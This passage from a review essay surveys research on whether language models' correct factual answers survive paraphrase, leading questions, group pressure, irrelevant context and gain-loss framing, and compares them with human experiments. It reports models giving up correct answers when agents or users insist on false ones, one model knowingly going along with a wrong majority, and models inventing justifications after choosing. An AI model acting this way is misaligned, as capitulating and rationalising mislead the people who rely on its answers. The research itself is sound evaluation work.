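Several groups of researchers have tested language models with ordinary paraphrases of factual questions, which is easy to do but has largely not been done with people. They have also tried stronger changes, such as questions that suggest a wrong answer and conversations in which others insist on one. All of these changes cause models to miss some questions they had answered correctly, but some models miss far more than others. Many papers report only average accuracy, from which readers can calculate a range for the right-to-wrong rate but not its exact value.

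### Ordinary paraphrases

The two small models that lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy in Navarro Carranza's test answered multiple-choice questions from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each answered about 300 questions from an easier set and 300 from a harder one, first as written and then as paraphrased by the other model. The answer options stayed the same.

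Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90 to 84 per cent on the easier questions and from 89 to 83 per cent on the harder ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 84 to 74 per cent and from 75 to 69 per cent. Based on these averages, Qwen lost between 7 and 18 per cent of its correct answers on the easier set and between 7 and 19 per cent on the harder set. Mistral lost between 12 and 31 per cent and between 8 and 41 per cent. The true rates are probably above the bottom of each range, because Navarro Carranza also saw some wrong answers become right, but the paper doesn't report how many answers changed.

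The test may overstate the effect of wording because some paraphrases added or dropped information, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question. It may also understate the effect, because when a paraphrase repeatedly failed the automatic checks, the program reused the original question, which could not cause a flip.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked more carefully that their paraphrases were equivalent. Two programs checked every paraphrase, and people who compared about 1,250 pairs of questions judged that the two had the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Thirteen models then answered two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. But for some models and question sets, up to 23 per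 cent of questions were marked differently under the original wording than under the majority of wordings.

Average accuracy can hide how much a model's answers depend on wording. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, was right 52.3 per cent of the time on the original wordings of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Faghih and colleagues scored its most frequent verdict across all wordings of each question, it was right 52.7 per cent of the time. But the verdict changed on 16.5 per cent of the questions. Since accuracy barely moved, about as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 therefore lost at most about 8 correct answers per 100 questions, or 15 per cent of those it had right. A single paraphrase could well make it lose more, because taking the most frequent verdict smooths out occasional errors.

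Models also often answered a paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it inconsistently. That is plausible for open questions, where a guess is unlikely to be right, though a model that gives several answers will sometimes be correct by luck.

### Comparisons that ignore known facts

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found better evidence that models fail to use what they know. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions like "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and asked separately for each river's length. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures. They would have been right considerably more often if they had followed those figures.

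Each pair came in 12 versions: three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and each wording named the items in both orders. Order mattered more than the other superficial cues that Lehmann and colleagues tested, such as how famous each item was. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. If the comparisons were otherwise equally hard, moving that item to the other position would reduce the model's correct answers by nearly half or more.

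Changes to the wording had less effect. Most models were less accurate when asked for the smaller item, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Asking for the smaller item changes the correct answer, so it isn't an equivalent rewording, but the same fact answers both questions. When three phrasings all asked for the larger item, models usually gave the same answer to each. Lehmann and colleagues report average accuracy and agreement here, so the exact rate at which rewording turned right answers wrong isn't available.

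These errors resemble the Moses illusion, in which people who know about Noah fail to use that knowledge. A model that picks the Danube may still have a correct and stable belief about the length of the Nile. But it may not have one about which river is longer, and if it chose the Nile mainly because the Nile came first in the question, its answer was correct by luck.

### Questions that name an answer

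A question can also suggest an answer without changing the evidence. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to classify descriptions of legal, financial and medical cases. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to file the claim against. Legal experts had labelled this a question about courts. The researchers used a neutral question that listed the possible categories, one that named the right category ("Is this a courts question?") or one that named a wrong category ("Is this a consumer question?").

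In the multiple-choice version, the correct option was the same whichever category the question named. The table gives each model's accuracy when the question named the right answer and when it named a wrong one, without arguing for either. The last column gives the range of possible rates at which a model went from right to wrong when the question named a wrong answer instead of the right one, calculated from the two averages and the share of cases the model got right under every version.

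| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 69% to 82% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 26% to 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 67% to 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 51% to 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 42% to 64% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 45% to 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 22% to 40% |
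| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 59% to 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 9% to 31% |

Many of the answers counted in these large losses were never signs of knowledge. The models scored only 55 to 62 per cent on neutral questions, so a small model that scores almost 90 per cent when the question names the right answer must get many of those answers right by picking whatever the question mentions. The neutral question is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, Mistral 7B still lost at least half of its correct answers when the question named a wrong one. Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same on both kinds of question, so it may have lost very few, although some gains and losses could have cancelled out.

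A simple habit of choosing the option named in the question fits the results at least as well as Kim and colleagues' account, in which the models reason from a false presupposition. "Is this a consumer question?" doesn't presuppose that it is one, and the models had to answer immediately, with no room to reason. When the researchers left the question neutral and highlighted details of the case that favoured a wrong answer, accuracy was only 3 to 8 points lower than when the highlighted details favoured the right one. That small difference is also consistent with a habit of choosing the named option.

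In a yes-or-no version, no model answered every variant of even one case correctly. Some of the wrong answers probably come from how the model read the question, as with Roper's double negative about the Holocaust, which makes the result less damning. The variants included "This is not a courts question, correct?", to which both "yes" and "no" are ambiguous in everyday English. A dispute with a shop could reasonably count as a consumer question too.

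### Pressure and irrelevant context

Others' opinions can reduce the number of correct answers a model gives even more than a leading question does. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) set up discussions about a single fact between ten agents, all copies of the same model. In some discussions, one or three of the agents kept arguing for a particular false answer. After each of 16 rounds, the researchers privately asked each of the remaining agents for its answer.

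Two of the six models, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, each answered 85 per cent of one question set correctly before any discussion. With three agents arguing for the false answer, HY3 switched to that answer on 25 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80 per cent. These right-to-wrong rates may be slightly low, because they leave out agents that ended up unsure or gave a different wrong answer.

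When no agents argued for the false answer, only 0.6 per cent of agents across the six models finished on it, so random variation alone does not explain the change. Agents that had given the false answer repeated it 86 per cent of the time when Huang and colleagues asked them for their own view, so they were not merely reporting what the group had said. Often they had not endorsed it in the discussion, whereas Asch's students mostly agreed with the group only in public.

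*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports similar losses when a user objects to an answer. Two small models gave up 42 and 43 per cent of their correct answers. When their first answer was wrong, the same kinds of objection led them to the right one only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time.

Like the switch from Marcelo Viana to Jacob Palis, these losses are not clear evidence of unsafe belief, because the new answers have a different basis. But the contrast between HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B, which did equally well on the original questions, shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how stable a model's factual answers will be.

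A change caused by irrelevant statements is harder to excuse. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the model 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," which have no bearing on where Surat is. The median model stopped labelling 51 to 53 per cent of the true statements about cities as true, depending on how the researchers had invented the names. For definitions of words, the figures were 49 and 67 per cent.

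Models withdrew fewer true statements when the fiction was familiar. After statements about places like Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, the median model withdrew 17 to 27 per cent of the true statements about cities. After statements using made-up words from well-known fiction, such as Roald Dahl's "snozzberry", it withdrew 29 to 34 per cent of the true definitions. The true statements that models withdrew were often ambiguous or about obscure things. For example, one placed Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

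But these rates overstate the loss of true beliefs. A model that moved from "true" to "neither true nor false" counted as having withdrawn the statement, even though it had not called it false. A long list of imaginary places may also have led the model to treat the questions as being about an imaginary world. If so, it was answering a different question, much as people who got the evolution statement with its preface were answering a different question from those who got it without.

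### Paraphrases that made no clear difference

Paraphrasing does not always change a model's behaviour measurably. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two things they would deal with first. In one situation, steady rain is falling on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must say which it would move under cover first. The researchers had another model paraphrase 285 such questions and kept the 262 paraphrases that two further models both accepted as equivalent. They compared how often four recent models chose the person or animal under each wording.

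None of the four models showed a reliable shift when the questions were paraphrased. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, put the person or animal first in 14.7 per cent of answers with the original wording and 11.7 per cent with the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be chance. But these are averages, and the share of individual answers that flipped could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 per cent. The estimate for another model, Jev 1.13, was so uncertain that the paraphrases could have lowered the share of such answers by 22 percentage points or raised it by 10.

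The questions also ask for a choice rather than a fact. Li and colleagues do not say that moving the dog first is wrong, so a model that changes its choice has not switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their results are more useful as a baseline for how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. When they asked each question four times in identical words, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each made conflicting choices on 35 to 38 per cent of the questions. That much variation would make a small effect of wording difficult to detect.

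### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models' answers usually depend less on wording, but size explains only part of the difference between models. In Framing QA, the larger models in each family were less easily drawn to a wrong answer, and in Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons they answered more consistently across wordings. On political opinions, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, found fewer reversals in models with 12 to 14 billion parameters than in models with 4 billion from the same families. However, the larger models also more often gave neutral or unclear answers, which the researchers did not count.

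Yu and colleagues provide the most direct figures on factual answers. The table shows the share of correct answers that each model lost after a single paraphrase. Two programs wrote the paraphrases, and the larger one was better at causing errors, so the higher figure in each cell usually comes from the larger program and the lower figure from the smaller.

| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
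|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% to 40% | 30% to 38% | 32% to 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% to 37% | 29% to 37% | 31% to 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23% to 35% | 25% to 38% | 25% to 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% to 40% | 37% to 46% | 23% to 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% to 38% | 44% to 50% | 21% to 42% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 7% to 8% | 5% to 6% |

Making Qwen2.5 ten times larger reduced its losses by 5 to 8 points against the weaker program. Against the stronger one, the increase in size made no difference on PopQA or TruthfulQA. DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger again, yet it did worse than Qwen2.5-32B on two of the three question sets. GPT-5 lost far fewer answers than any of them, even though it started with more correct ones. It initially got 69 per cent of the PopQA questions right, compared with 33 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, so the table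 can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

Some of a model's correct answers are also more fragile than others. When the weaker program paraphrased questions from SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 lost 33 per cent of its correct answers on one attempt and 46 per cent on at least one of five. If every correct answer had been equally fragile, about 86 per cent would have been lost at least once in five attempts. Most of the errors must therefore have fallen on the same questions, while more than half of the correct answers stayed correct under every paraphrase. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that some facts have more stable representations inside a model than others.

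Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, has had mixed results. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason this way, lost a smaller share of its correct answers than V3 on SimpleQuestions, a larger share on PopQA, and about the same share on TruthfulQA. R1 also answered more SimpleQuestions correctly to begin with, so the two models' rates on that dataset are based on different sets of questions.

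In Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points and increased how often their choices matched their own figures by about the same amount. Some choices still contradicted those figures, which is surprising because the task only requires recalling two numbers and comparing them. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

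Reasoning helped some newer models more with the choices that Li and colleagues studied. When asked the same question four times, MiniMax M3 made conflicting choices on 75 per cent of questions with reasoning off and 16 per cent when it could decide how much to reason. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 8 per cent with either no reasoning or maximum reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly less consistent with more reasoning.

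There seem to be no published right-to-wrong rates for models released in 2026 on plain paraphrases of factual questions. HY3 came out that year, but its 25 per cent loss followed a long argument with other agents rather than a paraphrase. The best available figures for a leading model are GPT-5's losses on Yu and colleagues' deliberately difficult paraphrases. Newer models may well do better.

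## Experiments that give the same changes to people and to models

The figures for people and models have so far come from different experiments, which used different questions and changed them in different ways. This makes it hard to judge the parity argument's claim that people lose correct answers about as often as models do. A few researchers have tested people and models with the same changes. Others have tested models with changes that earlier research tried on people, which is a weaker comparison but covers more kinds of change.

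### Instructions for labelling texts

Researchers often pay people to label texts, for example as offensive or harmless, and increasingly use language models for this. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested how much the labels depend on the wording of the instructions. Five open models released in 2023 and 2024 rated how offensive or polite texts were, decided whether replies were ironic, and named the emotion a text expressed. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks.

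The basic instruction for the first task was to choose one of five labels, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Li and colleagues changed it in small ways, such as reversing the list of labels or misspelling them, and in larger ways, such as adding definitions. The models labelled each text 100 times under each version, with random sampling. For each task, the researchers gave people either the basic instruction or one of nine changed versions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

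The researchers then compared the answers to each changed version with the answers to the basic one, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of answers that went to each label under the two versions, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over all the labels. It is zero when the shares are identical and largest when the two sets of answers have no label in common.

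The average score was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Chance differences between small samples inflate the human figure, so the gap may not mean that people are more fragile. If opinion were evenly split between two labels and the new instruction had no effect, the share choosing the first label would still typically differ by about 22 percentage points between two groups of ten people, compared with about 7 points between two sets of 100 model answers.

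The divergence that chance produces is roughly proportional to (*k* − 1)/*n*, where *k* is the number of labels in use and *n* is the number of answers in each set, so ten answers produce about ten times as much as 100. If people and models used all five offensiveness labels equally often, chance alone would produce a score of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 for people and about 0.01 to 0.1 for models, depending on which common version of the measure the researchers used. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and much of the human average may be noise.

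The researchers put more weight on how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, which suggests that people's answers depended less on which instruction they read. This is probably right, but the choice of changes exaggerates the contrast. For each task, the researchers chose six of the nine changes because these had caused the largest, middling and smallest shifts in the models' answers, so the models' scores were bound to be spread out. Noise in the human scores could also hide small real effects.

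Statistical tests on the human answers are more informative because they account for the small samples. The tests compared each changed version with the basic instruction.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | Moved people | No clear effect |
| Different words as labels | Moved people | Moved people |
| A scale from 1 to 7 instead of labels | Moved people | Not tested |
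| Misspelled labels | No clear effect | Moved people |
| Labels in capitals | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Added definitions | Moved people | No clear effect |
| A request for a confidence score | Moved people | No clear effect |
| A request for an explanation | Not tested | No clear effect |
| "Please be careful" | No clear effect | Moved people |

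Eight of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Most of the changes that affected people had also affected the models a lot. The exception was the instruction to be careful, which affected people much more than models.

However, several of these changes are not equivalent rewordings. The new emotion labels replaced "trust" with "confidence" and "boredom" with "monotony", and neither replacement means the same as the original. The misspelled list turned "pride" into "pried", a different word. Changing the answer options from five labels to seven numbers forces any respondent to answer differently.

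Reversing the list of offensiveness labels is a cleaner test because it keeps the same five labels and their meanings. The reversal changed people's answers, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and the test treated every answer as independent although each person had labelled 20 texts. A few unusually strict people in one group could therefore have shifted the results for many texts. Shuffling the emotion labels had no clear effect on people. In the models, label order caused some of the largest shifts among the changes that the researchers had expected to be harmless. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models, which fits the evidence, but the evidence doesn't show that people are unaffected.

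This is the closest comparison of people and models, but it can't settle premise 3 because the researchers deliberately chose subjective tasks. One person may read joy into "the dog ran towards me" and another fear, and neither is wrong, so changing a label doesn't mean going from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Because each person saw only one version, the experiment also can't show how many individuals would have changed their labels. Li and colleagues recommend testing more objective tasks next.

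### Habits in answering surveys

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, relied on earlier research for evidence of how people respond. They took questions from American opinion surveys and made five kinds of change that are known to affect people's answers. These included swapping "allow" for "forbid", as in Rugg's 1941 experiment, reversing the answer options, and turning a choice into a statement to agree or disagree with. They also scrambled letters or added typing errors, which they expected to make no difference to people. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions, and nine models answered each question 50 times.

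No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's for all five kinds of change, and every model's answers shifted in response to at least some of the spelling errors. The largest basic version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, was the most human-like, but typing errors or scrambled letters still shifted its answers to three of the five groups of questions. The chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, were less sensitive than the basic versions to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to the spelling errors.

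People who are confident of their opinions are usually harder to sway, but seven of the nine models showed no such pattern. This is the most interesting difference for the safety condition because a person's confidence, if it tracks how firmly they hold an answer, helps identify which answers could easily have been different. If a model's answers can shift just as much when they barely vary between attempts, their consistency doesn't help identify which ones are easily changed.

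These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The human responses were also partly assumed, because Tjuatja and colleagues did not give their altered questions to people. Li and colleagues later found that badly misspelled labels can shift people's answers too.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked more closely at one of the five habits, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Braun had five newer models classify legal texts, for example by judging whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun worded some questions as a choice between two named options and others as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"

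In English, the models' answers leaned the opposite way from people's. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the second of the two named options, such as "void", for 37 per cent of the texts, but answered no for 63 per cent when Braun asked whether the first option was right. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

The models seem to have tended to reject whatever statement they were asked about. This fits Braun's counts better than his own conclusion, which is that they were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. When he asked whether GPT-4o disagreed that the first option was right, it said "yes" for 57 per cent of the texts, so it again rejected the first option more often than when it chose between the two. The other four models did the same. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to this question with how often the model had chosen the second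 option, although "no" now stood for the first. Under either explanation, the models did not show the human habit, but the human evidence comes from surveys and not from people reading the same contracts.

Newer models differ in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found both leanings among 29 models that answered questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Changing how a question expressed a negation, for instance from "incorrect" to "not correct", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Although the questions have correct answers, "Is it not correct that he might be there?" is ambiguous in ordinary English, and a person could easily answer "yes" to mean that he might. The study did not test people, so it is unknown how much the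 same changes in wording would have affected their accuracy.

Guesses about how people would respond can be wrong. Webson and Pavlick found that models performed well even with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and took this as a sign that models don't understand instructions as people do. They assumed that people would do badly with such instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. People given irrelevant instructions worked out the intended task and did well, as the models had. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them, but the models did not.

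In the misleading case, people changed their answers more than the models did, which was sensible. Suppose a worker has been judging whether one sentence follows from another, and is then asked whether the two sentences are about the same subject. The worker should give different answers because the question has changed. A model that answers as before looks stable only because it has not followed the new instruction, so stable answers are a sign of safe belief only if the question has stayed the same.

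### Gains and losses

In the disease problem, people choose differently when a programme is described as saving lives than when it is described as letting people die. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models for this effect in November 2026 with four scenarios: an outbreak, a financial reserve, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a safe option that kept a third of what was at stake and a gamble that kept all or nothing. The models saw every scenario described both as gains and as losses. In some runs, they could first read up to four of seven information cards about the options.

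Without cards, all six models chose the safe option much less often when the scenario described losses.

| Model | Chose the safe option, gains | Chose the safe option, losses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |

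The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students had opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option in 69 per cent of decisions about gains and 49 per cent of those about losses, a gap that rounds to 19 points. The students always saw the outbreak and the reserve as gains, and later the storm and the wildfire as losses, so the topic and the order may have widened or narrowed their gap. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore decline to compare the sizes of the students' and models' gaps, and these results don't show that the models were up to four times as sensitive as people.

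Other human results are closer to the models' gaps. The gap was 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, and 47 points among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers. Four of the six models had larger gaps than that, and two had smaller ones. This is one of the few changes that greatly shift the answers of ordinary people, experts and models in the same direction.

Giving the models cards made the gap smaller in most cases. With up to four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, to 66. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. A model given these cards might choose the safe option more often in both versions without becoming less sensitive to wording. The gap also depended on how the scenarios were phrased. Without cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original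 scenarios and two paraphrases of each.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on the same three pairs of gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places, while reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did. Order affected people's choices about as little as it affected the reasoning models'. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two groups.

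Ge and colleagues report the same division for what they call gain-loss framing, but their two versions had different outcomes, not the same outcomes in different words. One version offered a choice between an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 dollars and a certain win of 3,500. In the other, those amounts were losses. Someone who goes by the average result should take the gamble in the first version and the certain loss in the second, and the researchers counted that switch as consistent. Their result therefore shows that reasoning models calculate well with both gains and losses, but not whether describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost would sway them.

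The human figures are also averages across all 360 people. People were more evenly divided than the models, so many individual switches could have cancelled out. The results show only that the order of the gambles did not push people strongly in one direction.

The advantage of reasoning models also seems to depend on the task. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 medical, financial, legal and career decisions. They worded the same odds in two ways, for example as an 80 per cent chance of success or a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that had seemed insensitive to framing in Ge and colleagues' experiment, changed its advice in 33 per cent.

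Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain". Only 0.6 per cent of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. For the safety condition, becoming unsure is a much less serious failure than reversing the answer. Zhang and colleagues also asked three of the models the same questions repeatedly, and found that advice differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeats of the same description. Putting the probability into a standard form before the model answered cut the changes from 34 to 7 per cent. People took part only as judges of the models' replies, so there is no human rate to compare with these.

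Reasoning helps more with gambles than with advice, perhaps because a model can calculate the average result of a gamble however the prompt describes it, but it cannot calculate whether an 80 per cent chance is good enough to justify an operation. Recalling a fact, such as the capital of Germany, is more like giving advice, because calculation cannot supply the answer. This could explain why step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects on factual answers.

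The largest shift came from a voting dilemma. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, told 82 models that everyone alive must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others also choose B. The models chose B in 4 per cent of answers when the question stated the danger to the individual directly, and in 69 per cent when it described what would happen to everyone if a majority chose A or if a majority chose B.

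The two versions have the same consequences, except that the second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. The first includes an explicit statement that choosing A guarantees survival, but readers of the second have to work this out. A speaker who stresses that guarantee seems to be recommending A, much as a speaker who calls beef "75% lean" seems to be recommending the beef. Many people might respond to that hint too, but Wang and Zhang tested only models. The dilemma also has no agreed correct answer.

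### Emotional stories

Some changes that influence people seem to have almost no effect on models. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models decisions governed by explicit rules. In one, a loan applicant needed a credit score of 680 and had 672. Half of the prompts added a moving account of the applicant's hardship, and the other half an equally long passage on an irrelevant topic, such as a botanical garden.

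The emotional accounts changed the average approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. The decision differed in 2.9 per cent of matched pairs of prompts, with almost as many changes in the applicant's favour as against. Chun and Elkins attribute these changes to random sampling. When the facts changed enough to require a different decision, the models gave the right one 82 per cent of the time, so they were not simply rigid.

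Chun and Elkins contrast this with human effects of 0.3 to 0.8, measured by Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages. Effects of that size would raise a 50 per cent approval rate to about 65 or 86 per cent. But the human figures come from other experiments, including studies of gains and losses and of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard evidence. A loan officer who only has to notice that 672 is less than 680 has an easier task than a juror weighing conflicting testimony. People might apply such a simple rule nearly as well as the models, particularly if they also knew that hardship didn't count.

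The result does show that a model's sensitivity to wording depends on the kind of change. Models that react to the order of a list can ignore a heartbreaking story, at least when a clear rule settles the matter. However, seven of the eight models complied when the prompt directly ordered them to approve the application regardless.

### Models that know the experiment

Psychology textbooks describe the disease problem and Asch's line experiment, including how participants responded, and models' training data probably contains many such descriptions. A model that gives the typical human answers may be swayed by the wording, or it may be reproducing those descriptions.

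In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. Some prompts named the famous experiment the model was taking part in, while others presented the same task as routine work. Bose also compared the textbook versions with invented ones, such as one that replaced the disease outbreak with a failure in a delivery network.

When the prompt did not name the experiment, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B chose the safe option almost every time, with a gap of only 2 points between outcomes described as gains and as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the gap rose to 62 points in the textbook version and 79 in the invented one. If the model had just been repeating the published result for the disease problem, the textbook version should have produced the larger gap. The model had more likely learned what usually happens in framing experiments and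 acted accordingly, though Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

The contrast was even sharper in the line experiment, where GPT-OSS-120B never followed a unanimous wrong majority when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83 per cent of the time when told that the task was Asch's experiment. In some of these answers, it identified the correct line and then wrote that it would go along with the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

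In Huang and colleagues' discussions, the same GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80 per cent of its correct factual answers when three other agents argued against them. No prompt there mentioned Asch, and the model had to remember the facts under discussion, whereas Bose's prompt gave the lengths of the lines. The model may therefore give way easily on what it remembers but not on what it can check, and its behaviour in a famous experiment is weak evidence of how firmly it holds its factual beliefs.

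If a model is acting the part of a participant, the wording has not changed its belief, so its altered answers are poor evidence that the belief was unsafe or that models share a human weakness. But recognition of the experiment can't explain all the results, because Chandramouli and Gernand's models showed large gaps without any mention of an experiment, and did so for storms and wildfires as well as for disease. The textbook problem may have contributed to the gaps that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after they had read some cards, since most of those gaps came from the one scenario in which 400 people would die. However, the explicit mention of death could have had the same effect on a model that had never seen the textbook problem.

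People, especially psychology students, can also recognise a famous experiment. Researchers can reduce this problem for both people and models by using unfamiliar material, as Li and colleagues did with their labelling tasks.

### What moves people, models or both

| Change | Effect on people | Effect on models | Same materials for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer labels | Clear | Large | Yes |
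| Reversed or shuffled labels | Found in one task of two | Often large | Yes |
| Misspelled labels | Found in one task of two | Measurable | Yes |
| A request to be careful | Found in one task of two | Small | Yes |
| Two gambles in the opposite order | Small on average | Large, except in reasoning models | Yes |
| Misleading instructions | People follow them | Models largely don't | Yes |
| Gains described as losses | Large in the classic problem | Large in six models | In part |
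| A statement to agree or disagree with | More agreement | Varies, often less agreement | No |
| An emotional story | Substantial in other settings | Almost none under clear rules | No |

Changing labels or gain-loss wording clearly affects the answers of both people and models. Superficial features such as the order of a list affect models more than people, although they have little effect on some reasoning models. Misleading instructions mainly affect people. Emotional stories may too, but the experiments didn't test people on the rules that the models applied. The table doesn't support the idea that people's answers are stable and models' answers are not. It doesn't support premise 3 either, because hardly any of the matched comparisons had correct answers that a person or model could be led to abandon.

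The parity argument most needs a matched test on factual questions. People and models would answer the same easy questions in plain wording and in ordinary paraphrases, and researchers would count how many correct answers each group lost when the questions were paraphrased. Reusing Yu and colleagues' paraphrases would be the quickest way to start, but many of their questions are too obscure for most people, so questions that nearly everyone can answer would be more useful.

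People would need perhaps a week between the two wordings, and some would have to see the original both times to show how often answers change without a rewording. Both people and models should be able to say "don't know", and should get a follow-up question after a wrong answer. If people lost 2 per cent of 1,000 correct answers, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, or somewhat more because each person would answer several questions. A test of that size would be precise enough to tell whether people do much better than GPT-5, which lost between 5 and 10 per cent of its correct answers to a single difficult paraphrase.

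## How strict a safety standard can be if people are to pass it

Nobody seems to have run that matched test, but existing evidence about people rules out some versions of the safety condition. A version that hardly any human belief could pass gives us no reason to single out models. How strict the condition is depends on how many rewordings an answer has to survive, which wrong answers count against the belief behind it, and how broadly we describe the belief's basis.

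### Surviving every rewording or most of them

Defenders of the safety condition disagree about how much error is compatible with knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson and Sosa allow none, so one false belief in any nearby situation rules out knowledge. Pritchard allows a few, as long as none is in a situation very close to the actual one.

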